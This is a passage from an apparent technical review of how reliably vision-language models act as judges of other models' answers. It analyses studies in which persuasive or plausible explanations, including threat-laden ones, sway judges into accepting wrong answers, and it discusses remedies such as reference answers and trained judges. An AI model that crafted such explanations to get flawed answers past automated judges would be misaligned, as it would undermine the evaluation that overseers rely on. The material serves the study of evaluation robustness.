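Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but the rejection rates determine both measures. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.16) ≈ −1. Then, with CRR for the correct rejection rate and IRR for the incorrect rejection rate,

$$d' = z(\mathrm{CRR}) - z(\mathrm{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\mathrm{CRR}) + z(\mathrm{IRR})\right]$$

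The average rates without an explanation were 42.4% and 23.3%, which give

$$d' = -0.192 + 0.729 \approx 0.54, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.192 - 0.729) \approx -0.46$$

With a plain explanation the rates were 29.7% and 12.6%, and

$$d' = -0.533 + 1.146 \approx 0.61, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.533 - 1.146) \approx -0.84$$

The criterion fell by about 0.4, while discriminability rose by less than 0.1. If discriminability had stayed at 0.54 and only the criterion had changed, the two rates would have been about 28% and 13%, close to the observed rates.

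This calculation is approximate because *z* is nonlinear, so applying it to average rates does not give the average of the judges' own values. Cai and colleagues calculated the criterion and discriminability for each judge before averaging. The criterion fell by an average of 0.39 with plain or persuasive explanations and 0.45 with chains of thought, moving towards acceptance for 12 of the 14 judges. Discriminability rose by an average of 0.04 to 0.09, but it increased for only about half of the judges and fell for the rest.

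### How secure is that reading?

The shift in the criterion is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.50 to −0.29 for plain explanations. The claim about discriminability is weaker. The interval for its change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and discriminability was only about 0.5 to begin with, so the explanations could have made the judges noticeably worse or better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

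The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, *d′* changes when the criterion moves, even if the judge's ability stays the same. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three text-only language models over 168,000 trials of factual questions and found that the assumption failed for all three. The usual test plots the *z* values of the two acceptance rates against each other, and equal widths give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes from 0.52 to 0.84, so the signal curve was wider than the noise curve.

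If image judges also have a wider curve for right answers than for wrong ones, becoming more willing to accept answers would by itself lower their measured *d′*. The true improvement in JUPE would then be somewhat larger than the small measured rise. Ratings on a scale can show whether the widths differ, and JUPE has four-level verdicts, but Cai and colleagues calculated *d′* only from whether judges accepted or rejected each answer.

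*Represented but misread* (2026) also supports the idea that a prompt can move a language model's criterion. Models judged whether texts were written by an AI, and raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% made them readier to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. The paper concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. If so, an explanation can also move the criterion, because it is part of the prompt.

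Cai and colleagues tried to reverse the shift in criterion, which should be easy to do, by instructing ten of the judges to be conservative in accepting the candidate answer. With persuasive explanations, correct rejection rose from 24.4% to 30.4% and incorrect rejection from 11.3% to 14.3%. By the formulas above, this undoes less than 0.2 of the shift and leaves discriminability almost unchanged. The effect also varied by judge, with correct rejection rising by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and falling by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B. Warning the judge that the explanation might bias it raised average correct rejection by less than 1 point, and telling it to settle on its own answer first raised it by about 3.

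With a discriminability of 0.54, even a perfectly placed criterion gives only about 61% accuracy on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so restoring the criterion would not make these judges good. A judge needs better evidence about the picture to exceed that accuracy.

### What in the explanation matters

Extra words alone do not produce the effect, since the empty text moved the criterion slightly towards rejection, by 0.08. The empty text is not a perfectly neutral control, however. It is harder to read than the other explanations and ends with only "moderate confidence", which may have made the judges a little more cautious.

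The borrowed explanation had by far the largest effect of any condition, moving the criterion by 0.95 towards rejection. The judges then rejected more than half of the right answers, although the answers had not changed and they had been told to judge whether the final answer was correct. Cai and colleagues take the two controls as evidence that support for the specific answer helps cause plausibility capture. The effect of the borrowed explanations also suggests that judges grade the explanation along with the answer, so its quality sways their verdicts on both right and wrong answers.

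Persuasive language did not make judges accept more wrong answers than plain chains of thought did. The comparison is fairly direct because the persuasive texts are rewrites of those chains of thought, and they lowered correct rejection slightly less than the originals (12.5 points against 13.8). Three language models rated how much rhetoric the texts for each technique contained, and the ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered correct rejection by 15.2 points when the writer could see the image, and packing the text with information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. The techniques that worked best also varied from judge to judge.

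In one exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the criterion moved towards rejection by about 0.12 with every kind of plausible explanation and by 0.11 with the empty text, so the content of a supporting explanation seems to have made no difference. In the other, GPT-5.6 Luna, the criterion barely moved, but discriminability rose by 0.50 with plain explanations and by 0.29 with the empty text. It is unclear why an empty text would help.

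Cai and colleagues also built a set of 120 questions about objects in everyday photographs, each with one right and one wrong answer. On this set, plain explanations did lower the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna rejected wrong answers, from 75.0% to 70.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5% to 90.8%, and the open models' rate fell by 20.3 points on average. The strongest commercial judges are much less affected than small open ones, though they also had less trouble seeing the answer in these simpler pictures.

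On the same photographs, the researchers drew a red box around the object that the candidate answer named. The box is accurate even when the answer is wrong, because it only shows where that object is. On average, the 12 judges tested rejected wrong answers 73.0% of the time without an explanation and 57.5% of the time with a plain one. Adding the box to the explanation lowered the rate to 50.3%.

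Two further tests used six of the open judges, with verdicts converted to a scale from 0 to 100. When the explanation and the answer were separate fields in the prompt, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 14 points. When the two formed one continuous reply, as a chatbot would write it, the rise was 20 to 23 points. The main results may therefore understate the effect for ordinary replies.

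Asking the judges to reason step by step before the verdict reduced the rise to between 10 and 12 points, but it also raised the ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation, from 55.5 to 61.9. Wrong answers with plain explanations were rated higher than when the judges gave a verdict directly. The judges were small models prompted to reason step by step, and commercial judges with extended reasoning may behave differently.

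### Questions the judges can answer

On the main set, many judges could not answer the questions themselves, so an explanation might sway them only because they did not know better. The 70 easy questions reduce that problem, because the judges answered 93.2% of them correctly when asked directly. As judges, they rejected about 84% of the invented wrong answers when no explanation was included and about 77% when a persuasive one was. The rejection rate fell for 11 of the 14 judges, including a 6.2-point drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had answered every question correctly.

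The explanation lowered the correct rejection rate by 7 points on the easy questions and 12.5 points on the main set, but percentages near the top of the scale move less for the same shift in the judges' criterion. In standard deviations, the drops were about 0.25 and 0.34, so knowing the answer protected the judges less from the explanation than the percentages suggest.

These figures imply a minimum for how often judges accept an answer that contradicts their own. Zou and colleagues gave examples of this but did not count how often it happened. The judges answered about 7% of the easy questions wrongly. Even if they accepted the wrong candidate on every one of those, they must have accepted another 9% or so on questions they answered correctly. With persuasive explanations, that minimum rises to about 16%.

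The easy set includes no correct candidate answers, so it cannot be used to separate the criterion from discriminability. Cai and colleagues also tested only persuasive explanations on it.

### Judging with a blank image

Cai and colleagues repeated the main test on 11 judges, replacing the real image with a blank one. Discriminability was lower with the blank image in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation, so the judges use the image. In pairwise judging, Zou and colleagues had found that the image adds at most about 4 points of accuracy.

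The two results are compatible once they are on the same scale. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{CRR} - \mathrm{IRR})$$

so the accuracy that the image adds is half of the change in the gap between the two rejection rates. Without an explanation, the gap was 16.7 points with the real image and 5.6 with the blank one, and half of the difference is about 5.6 points. The last column below gives this figure for each condition, and the other columns are in percent.

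| Explanation | Correct rejection, real image | Correct rejection, blank | Incorrect rejection, real image | Incorrect rejection, blank | Accuracy added by the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 59.9 | 25.9 | 54.3 | 5.6 |
| Plain | 25.7 | 37.1 | 12.8 | 29.6 | 2.7 |
| Chain of thought | 25.0 | 34.4 | 11.0 | 26.0 | 2.8 |
| Persuasive | 25.6 | 35.8 | 12.1 | 28.1 | 2.9 |

When the judge reads an explanation, the image adds just under 3 points, within the range that Zou and colleagues found for pairs of full-length answers. The image helps in 40 out of 44 cases, but the image reliance score shows that it helps only a little. It adds about twice as much when the judge sees a bare answer. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that judges rely on the image more when correctness decides the comparison, as it always does in JUPE.

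Five or six points is also large for these judges, which score only about 8 points above guessing when given the real image and no explanation. The image accounts for two-thirds of that margin. The 11 judges do not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Luna, so the image could contribute more for stronger models.

The blank picture also made the judges more cautious, but adding an explanation offset this. Without an explanation, the judges accepted 57% of wrong answers when they could see the picture and 40% when it was blank. With a plain explanation and a blank picture, they accepted 63%, slightly more than when they saw the picture but had no explanation.

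Judges varied widely. Qwen3-VL-32B rejected more than 80% of all answers when the picture was blank, with or without a plain explanation. Gemma 3-12B rejected 60% of wrong answers about a blank picture when they came alone, but 16% when they came with a plain explanation.

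## Not seeing the error, and seeing it but not using it

A judge that prefers a wrong answer may have misread the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly and followed the candidate's text anyway, as the judge in the park bench example seems to have done. On Cai and colleagues' easy questions, judges sometimes accepted answers that contradicted their own, but those figures give only a minimum for the whole set. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) sorted judges' errors one by one into these two causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*.

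One example asks how many more Nobel Prize winners Canada had than Italy in the 1990s. The table shows 8 for Canada and 1 for Italy, so the correct answer is 7. The candidate answer gave Canada 7 and Italy 3, a difference of 4. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a small open model trained for judging, wrote the correct counts and difference in its assessment, but then called the candidate's answer accurate and scored it 5 out of 5. The human score was 1.

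The judge's written reasoning is rarely this revealing. In another example, the candidate miscounted the green particles in two flasks as 9 and 7. The judge started counting several times, also arrived at 9 and 7, and gave the answer a 5. It may have miscounted too or copied the candidate's numbers. We can only tell which by asking the judge the question without showing it the candidate's answer.

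### The definition and the probe

Park and colleagues use the term perceptual judgment bias for a judge's failure to penalise an answer whose claims about the image are false. Let *x* be the image and question together, *r_c* a correct response, *r_w* a response that misdescribes the image, and *s* the judge's score. The judge makes an error when

$$s(x, r_w) \ge s(x, r_c)$$

A tie therefore counts as an error, because the judge has not marked the false answer down.

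Now let *π\*(v)* stand for the facts that people have verified in the image *v*, and *π_J(v)* for what the judge perceives in it. The two causes are:

- **Misperception:** *π_J(v) ≠ π\*(v)*. The judge has the picture wrong.
- **Response anchoring:** *π_J(v) = π\*(v)*. The judge perceives the image correctly when asked directly, yet judges by what the candidate says about it.

Nobody can observe *π_J(v)*, so the researchers asked the judge the visual question directly as a substitute probe. When the judge misranked a pair, they counted the error as misperception if it also failed the direct question, and as response anchoring if it answered correctly.

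The pairs came from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. Each contained a correct response and a version of it with altered visual details, such as a different count or color, and otherwise sound reasoning. The results, in percent of pairs, were:

| Judge | All errors | Misperception | Response anchoring | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 | 69.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 76.6 |

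Response anchoring accounts for 54% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors and 60% of Flex-Judge's. In their conference slides, Park and colleagues call it a more significant issue than failing to see the image correctly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the two causes are only 2.4 points apart, and distinguishing that gap from chance would take about 2,000 pairs. Flex-Judge's gap is 4.7 points, which would take about 400 pairs to distinguish from chance.

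The judge's overall pass rate on the probe also matters, but the table doesn't include it. Suppose Flex-Judge answered 80% of the direct questions correctly. It would then have misjudged 14.1 of every 80 pairs that it perceived correctly, or 18%, and 9.4 of every 20 that it misperceived, or 47%. The judge would be much more likely to reach a wrong verdict when it misread the picture, and anchoring errors would be more numerous only because it usually read the picture correctly.

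Response anchoring is also assigned by elimination, so it covers every error a judge makes after passing the probe, including ties, careless scoring and a preference for whichever answer came first. In the Nobel example, the judge clearly failed to use what it saw, but some of the other errors in that column may be unrelated to the candidate's claims.

Both judges are small, and the split could differ for a large one. In tests by Cai and colleagues, explanations swayed small open models much more than the strongest commercial ones.

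### Corrupting the reasoning as well

The researchers also made a third version of each response, with both altered visual details and faulty reasoning. The judges preferred the correct response to this version more than 80% of the time. When only the visual details were wrong, the judges' accuracy was more than 10% lower.

Park and colleagues conclude that the judges rely on faulty reasoning to reject answers, and miss visual errors when the reasoning is fluent. This fits the results of Cai and colleagues, whose judges rejected about three-quarters of wrong answers when the explanation belonged to another question. But an answer with two mistakes is also easier to reject than an answer with one, whatever the mistakes are. The comparison lacks a response with correct visual details and faulty reasoning. If judges easily rejected that response too, it would strengthen Park and colleagues'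 explanation.

### What an own-answer reference could repair

The probe and the own-answer reference both begin with the judge answering the question without seeing the candidates, so the reference can directly repair only the errors that the probe classifies as response anchoring. In those cases the judge's own answer is correct, and comparing the candidates with it could reverse the verdict. When the judge has misperceived the image, its own answer is wrong too, so the reference repeats the mistake.

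For Flex-Judge, the best possible result is

$$76.6\% + 14.1\% = 90.7\%$$

and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B it is 69.5% + 16.4% = 85.9%. These ceilings are inferences from the table, and they rest on two generous assumptions. The judge would have to follow its reference every time it had been anchored on the candidate, and it would have to lose none of its correct verdicts, although a wrong own answer could overturn some of them.

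A wrong reference might occasionally help, but only by luck, which is too unreliable to count on when choosing a method. For example, if the judge's own answer to the Nobel question were 5, it would match neither the correct 7 nor the candidate's 4, and the judge might reconsider and choose correctly.

The ceilings also apply only to pairs like these, which differ in a visual detail that changes the final answer. They don't apply to long descriptions, where the judge's own answer may leave out the disputed details.

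### Is one direct question a fair probe?

The probe is close to ideal for calculating the ceiling, which depends only on whether the judge's own answer is right, whatever the reason. A single question is a less reliable test of what the judge perceives, and can overstate or understate it.

A model can answer correctly without using the image. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions each, then replaced every image with a black one. In 18.6% of the 9,000 cases, the models detected that the image was missing, but their output probabilities barely changed. That share depends on the cutoff for "barely", which they set near the 25th percentile of all cases. Over a third of the questions only asked whether some object was present, which a model can often guess. If a judge guesses correctly on the probe and then misranks the pair, the error counts as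 response anchoring even though the judge never saw the relevant detail.

A model can also answer wrongly even when it has the visual information. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues showed ten models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a blue banana. Some models answered "yellow", yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could recover the color almost equally well whether the model had answered correctly or not. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also reports models that attend to the right part of the image and still give the wrong answer.

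This evidence suggests that some errors the probe counts as misperception are also failures to use what the model has seen. The model's expectations override the image before any candidate answer is involved. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction for question answering. It calls an error a perceptual failure if the evidence the model extracts lacks the relevant detail, and a process failure if the detail is there but the answer doesn't follow from it.

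There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Hong and Quan point out that a classifier may find information in a model's activations that the model itself doesn't use. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to label 8,573 failed answers from 24 models, and attributes at most about 6% of them to reasoning wrongly from correctly read facts. But Claude saw only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, so it could not detect information that a model had but didn't express.

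Information that the judge picks up from the image but doesn't use in its answer can't improve an own-answer reference, because the reference contains only what the judge writes. This information is also hard to recover by other means. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) located the parts of eleven open models that carry evidence from the image into the answer. Removing these parts made some answers follow the model's expectations instead of the image, but amplifying them corrected only 12–33% of the cases in which expectations had overridden the image.

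#### Weak and strong perception

The probe also returns a yes or a no, while perception is a matter of degree. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models questions with an image that supported one answer and a text passage that supported another. They blurred the images and scrambled the passages to different degrees, and found that a simple sum predicted which answer a model would prefer:

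$$L = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

*L* is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The terms *e_T* and *e_V* are the evidence from the text and the image, each measured separately, *β_T* and *β_V* are the weights the model gives them, and *π_0* is the model's preference before it sees either. On combinations of blur and scrambling not used to fit the sum, it explained 80–86% of the variation for three of the models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma 3. A rule that follows the more confident source did clearly worse for every model, so the models combine evidence from both.

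A candidate answer may affect a judge much as the passage affected these models, although they were not judging. Suppose both weights are 1 and the judge has no prior preference. Its evidence from the image is weak, worth 0.5 in favor of the correct answer. Asked directly, it gives that answer a probability of 62% and passes the probe. A candidate's text then adds 1.5 against that answer, and the probability falls to 27%. A judge with strong evidence from the image, worth 3, would start at 95% and still be at 82% after reading the same text.

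Both judges pass the probe, but only the one with weak evidence makes an error. The probe would count that error as response anchoring, even though better perception would have prevented it. The two causes are therefore less separate than they appear in the table, and a judge with better perception might make fewer errors of both kinds.

The same arithmetic may explain why a reference the judge writes itself could help even though it adds no new information. Writing it turns the judge's weak impression of the image into a definite sentence, which the judge then reads as text alongside the candidate's answer. This is a conjecture from experiments on question answering. If it is right, writing the reference also has a drawback, because a weak and mistaken impression would become a definite sentence too.

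#### Wording

A judge's answer to the direct question can also depend on the question's wording. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried eight phrasings on three models, with 100 pictures each. Results agreed across phrasings 93.9% of the time on whether the model followed the image or the expectation, but only 81.7% of the items gave the same result under all eight. *PARC* (2025) found that every model it tested was sensitive to prompt changes, though the models handled simple rephrasing better than changes that alter the expected answer.

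The result for nearly one item in five depends on how the question is worded, so asking it only one way could move errors from one column of the table to the other. A better probe would ask the question several times in different words and record how often the judge is right. This would show how reliably the judge perceives the image and how often its own answer would be wrong as a reference.

### Training the judge without a reference

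Park and colleagues try to remove both causes by training a judge, Perception-Judge, that needs no reference once trained. Its training data start from MMPR, an existing collection of image questions with preferred and rejected answers. The researchers kept a preferred answer only if it matched the known solution. A strong vision-language model then listed three to six visual details that the answer depends on but the question doesn't state, and wrote two corrupted versions of the answer.

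An invented set for the Nobel table would look like this:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | Canada had 8 winners and Italy had 1, so Canada had 7 more. |
| Visual detail altered | Canada had 9 winners and Italy had 1, so Canada had 8 more. |
| Visual detail and reasoning altered | Canada had 9 winners and Italy had 1, so Canada had 10 more. |

The corrupted versions keep the format and level of detail of the original, so they are hard to identify by length. The researchers discarded any corrupted version whose final answer was still correct. About 3,000 sets remained, covering everyday photographs, science, mathematics, scanned documents and charts.

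During training, the judge scores all three responses, and its reward depends on how it ranks them. The target order is the one in the table, from best to worst. Park and colleagues describe the reward as an edit distance between the two rankings, but the values they list amount to something simpler. If *m* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, out of three, then

$$R = 1 - \frac{m}{3}$$

An assessment gets a reward of 1 for the right order and 0 for the reverse order or the wrong format. The judge writes five assessments of each set, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

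This reward weights all three pairs equally. A judge loses a third of the reward for ranking the visually false answer above the correct one, which is the mistake the training is meant to prevent, but it loses just as much for swapping the two wrong answers.

### How much the training helped

Training Flex-Judge cut its error rate on the altered pairs from 23.5% to 14.3%. Response anchoring fell from 14.1% to 7.6% and misperception from 9.4% to 6.7%, so about 70% of the improvement came from reduced anchoring. The trained judge's measured accuracy of 85.7% is 5 points below the ceiling for giving the untrained judge its own answer as a reference, but that ceiling assumes the reference fixes every anchoring error. By the same calculation, the trained judge could reach at most 93.3% with such a reference.

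The test may overstate the method's benefit, because its false answers contain the same kind of alterations as the training data. A judge could learn to recognise the style of the alterations instead of checking the picture, as a text-only reward model apparently did in the tests by Li, Wen and colleagues. Running Perception-Judge without the image would show how much of its improvement depends on using the image.

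The gain was much smaller on the original human-labelled pairs of MLLM-as-a-Judge, where accuracy excluding ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. For a second judge, trained from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, it rose from 66.3% to 69.1%. Many of these pairs differ in more than a visual detail, so better perception is enough to decide fewer of them.

Further training runs, all starting from Flex-Judge and using 10,000 examples each, separate the effect of the new data from that of the ranking reward. The scoring columns give the correlation with human scores, first as published and then as a plain average over the benchmark's 14 datasets, calculated from the published results for each dataset.

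| Training data | Reward | Scoring, as published | Scoring, plain average | Pairwise accuracy, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.404 | 0.303 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary preference pairs (MMPR) | Pairwise | 0.454 | 0.332 | 64.1% |
| Altered responses | Pairwise | 0.458 | 0.328 | 64.4% |
| Altered responses | Ranking | 0.476 | 0.359 | 64.8% |

Ordinary preference data account for about 70% of the published gain in scoring and a similar share of the gain in pairwise accuracy. With the same pairwise reward, the altered responses add almost nothing, and they do slightly worse than ordinary data on the plain average. The ranking reward contributes more than the new data do. But the results for these runs don't separate the two causes of error. The altered responses may well reduce response anchoring more than ordinary preference pairs do, and this comparison would not show it.

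The choice of average also affects the comparison with larger models. Park and colleagues describe their judge, Perception-Judge, as comparable to GPT-4o in scoring, with 0.466 for the main version against 0.439 for GPT-4o. But the GPT-4o figure is a plain average, and the plain average for Perception-Judge is 0.350.

After training, Perception-Judge still accepts some false descriptions. When a candidate answer claimed that a man in a photograph was holding a plate at a 90-degree angle, the judge repeated the candidate's argument about the plate's edges and called the answer quite accurate. Human annotators gave the answer the lowest score. The researchers attribute such failures to the underlying model's limited vision.

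*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) prompts the judge to describe the images first, then list the claims in each response, check them against its description, and finally give scores. Without training the judge, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 image-editing comparisons. On 500 reasoning comparisons, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, a net gain of about eight correct verdicts. The description partly serves as a reference, but the judge writes it with both responses in the prompt, so their claims can influence what it writes.

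## What a supplied reference changes

A supplied reference comes from outside the judge, so it cannot pick up the candidates' mistakes, as the description in MJ1 can. It lets the judge compare two texts instead of doing part of the visual check.

In an example from *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), a question asks which fruits in a photograph are in baskets and which are on the table. The correct answer lists "3 red strawberries" on the table, and an altered version lists "3 red raspberries". Without a reference, the judge has to tell from the photograph whether the berries are strawberries or raspberries. Given the correct answer, it only has to notice that one word is different.

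Each claim in a candidate answer can agree with the reference, contradict it or concern something the reference leaves out. The judge can recognise agreement and contradiction from the text, but needs the image to check anything the reference leaves out. In the cups example, the supplied reference "3" covers only the count.

### Judging without the image

If the reference covers everything that matters, the judge doesn't need the picture. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on this to train a vision-language model by reinforcement learning. The model starts with a shrunken image and can request the full-size one. Part of its reward depends on whether its final answer is correct. To decide this, a text-only language model receives the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and returns 1 or 0.

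Yang and colleagues deliberately did not give the judge the image. They write that text-only models judged more accurately and hallucinated less than vision-language models, and that leaving out the image made judging cheaper. They checked 1,000 verdicts and found no errors. If those verdicts are typical, the judge's true error rate is probably below 0.3%.

Comparing an answer with a reference still takes some understanding. One chart question asks for the gap in percent between two scenarios, and the answer key gives 47. The standard scoring program accepted 46 because it tolerates an error of 5%, but it rejected "47%" because it converted the percentage to 0.47. A language model can recognize that "47%" is right and 46 is wrong.

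However, the clean record applies to a restricted set of questions. For a training run with 130,000 questions, Yang and colleagues removed those without a unique answer, such as requests to describe an image or write an essay. A text-only judge also cannot check claims that the reference doesn't cover. If a candidate answered "three cups, two white and one green" and the reference were "3", the judge could confirm the count but could not know that the third cup is actually blue. A model trained on such verdicts would not be penalized for adding false details.

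### Planted errors in three judging formats

Khan and colleagues compared judging with and without a reference on much longer answers, using their FOCUS benchmark. Its image-to-text half starts from 600 image questions taken from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an answer to each question, and people reviewed these "gold" answers. Gemini then altered them to introduce 18 kinds of error, such as a swapped object, a wrong number or an invented detail. Human annotators confirmed an error in 1,253 of the altered answers and labelled another 473 as variations, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the score.

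Four judges, all at their highest reasoning setting, assessed the answers in three formats. Each format has its own definition of failure:

- **Single-answer:** The judge scores the gold answer and the altered answer separately, from 1 to 5. It fails if the score stays the same.
- **Pairwise:** The judge compares the gold answer with the altered one, in both orders. It fails if it doesn't choose the gold answer alone, so a tie is a failure.
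- **Reference-guided:** The judge scores the altered answer from 1 to 5 with the gold answer as a reference. It fails if it gives full marks.

The "errors" columns below give the failure rates in percent. The "harmless" columns give the results of the same test on the harmless variations, where the judge should see no difference, so a good judge has low numbers for errors and high numbers for harmless changes. The single-answer and pairwise figures are for the plainest prompt, which is the most similar to the reference-guided one.

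| Judge | Single-answer, errors | Single-answer, harmless | Pairwise, errors | Pairwise, harmless | Reference-guided, errors | Reference-guided, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 | 43.4 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 15.7 | 18.3 | 18.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 43.1 | 22.8 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 50.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 26.1 |

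Khan and colleagues also tried prompts with grading rules, with separate judgments of qualities such as relevance and clarity, or with both. Across all the prompts, judges missed 24.6–47.6% of the errors in single-answer judging and 11.6–22.8% in pairwise judging. With a reference, they missed 15.1–21.8%. The researchers conclude that pairwise judging is the most reliable format, followed by reference-guided judging and then single-answer judging.

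#### What the failure rates measure

The three definitions make that ranking less secure than it looks. A judge that gives both the gold answer and the altered one a 4 fails in single-answer judging, but giving the altered answer a 4 with the reference in view counts as a success, even if the judge never noticed the error. A judge that never gave full marks would have a failure rate of zero with a reference. The single-answer test also has a flaw. It only checks whether the score changed, so a judge that scored the altered answer higher than the gold one would not fail.

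With a reference, the judges gave harmless variations full marks in only 17–26% of cases, hardly more often than answers with real errors. They seem to have marked down almost any departure from the reference. The prompt encourages this by reserving the top score for a response that "closely matches the reference answer". The judges may still have deducted more for errors than for harmless changes, but a test that counts only full marks cannot detect that.

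Pairwise judging has the same problem. The judges chose the gold answer over a harmless variation about 85% of the time, roughly as often as they chose it over an answer with an error. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the gold answer more often over harmless variations (87%) than over errors (77%). Some of the judges' success in this format may therefore come from preferring the original text to an edited one. Or some of the "harmless" changes may have made the answer slightly worse.

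The pairwise and reference-guided judges in FOCUS also receive the same two texts, and the only difference is that the reference-guided judge is told which one is the gold answer. Their failure rates are similar, even though this information should be a large advantage. The main difficulty may be finding the disputed detail, which any second text helps with. But the two definitions of failure differ too much to establish this. Khan and colleagues did not test pairwise judging with a separate reference, which would have been a more direct comparison.

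In 174 of the 1,253 altered answers, the planted error is a loss of precision, detail or nuance rather than a false statement. One answer describes a "stack of items" where the gold answer has a tall stack of hardcover books. A judge without a reference has little reason to mark this down, because everything in the answer is true. Here the reference helps by showing how complete an answer should be, not by correcting the judge's view of the picture.

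#### Two advantages built into the test

The altered answers were edited copies of the references, so an error was often the only difference between the two texts. Khan and colleagues therefore generated new references that gave the same information in different words. With these references, Gemini's failure rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. Both remained far below their single-answer rates, so the low failure rates don't depend on nearly identical wording. However, real candidate answers also differ from a reference in which details they mention.

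Gemini 3.1 Pro had the other advantage, because it wrote the gold answers and inserted the errors before serving as a judge. It had the lowest failure rate with a reference and in every pairwise comparison. It may have favored its own writing, although the altered answers are also mostly its writing. The selection of questions may matter more, because Gemini had already produced an acceptable answer to every question in the benchmark and the other three judges might not have. The comparison between formats is therefore more reliable than the comparison between judges.

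### Safety judgments in Japanese

In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) varied the image and the reference separately. Each test item combines a picture with a short message that is harmful only when the two appear together. One item has a picture of a banknote and the message "I am going to print a million of these." The human-written reference answer explains that printing money is a serious crime.

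Five models responded to such items, and people rated the responses from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 means the response is unsafe, and 3 means it is safe but not useful. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o then judged about 400 responses on the same scale. In the table, precision is the share of responses the judge flagged as unsafe that people also rated unsafe. Recall, or the correct rejection rate, is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flagged. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for safe and unsafe responses into one score, with a maximum of 1.

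| Judge | Image | Reference | Macro F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | No | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | Yes | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | No | No | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | No | Yes | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
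| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Judges with the reference but no image did about as well as judges with the image but no reference (0.70 and 0.68 for Gemini, 0.66 and 0.67 for GPT-4o). We would expect this if a reference can replace part of the visual check. Gemini did best when it had both the image and the reference.

When GPT-4o had the image, adding the reference doubled the number of unsafe responses it found but lowered its precision from 0.45 to 0.30. Noe and colleagues looked at the errors and found that it was penalising safe but very short responses, such as "No", because they differed from the detailed reference. People had not rated these responses highly either, but had not called them unsafe. GPT-4o partly treated the reference, an example of a very good response, as the minimum for a safe one.

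Signal detection theory, used earlier to analyse the effect of explanations, helps to separate these changes. People rated about 11% of the responses unsafe. Writing *u* for that share, *P* for precision and *R* for recall, the share of safe responses that a judge wrongly flags is

$$\mathrm{IRR} = \frac{R\,u\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-u)}$$

When the reference is added, the share of safe responses wrongly rejected rises from about 5% to 20% for GPT-4o with the image, and from about 3% to 5% for Gemini. In standard deviations, GPT-4o's criterion moved towards rejection by about 0.9 and Gemini's by about 0.3. Discriminability rose by only 0.15 to 0.2 for each judge, and with roughly 40 unsafe responses in the set, an increase of that size could be chance. The clearest effect of the reference was to make both judges stricter, which is useful for a judge that misses two-thirds of unsafe responses but does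 not in itself make it better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones.

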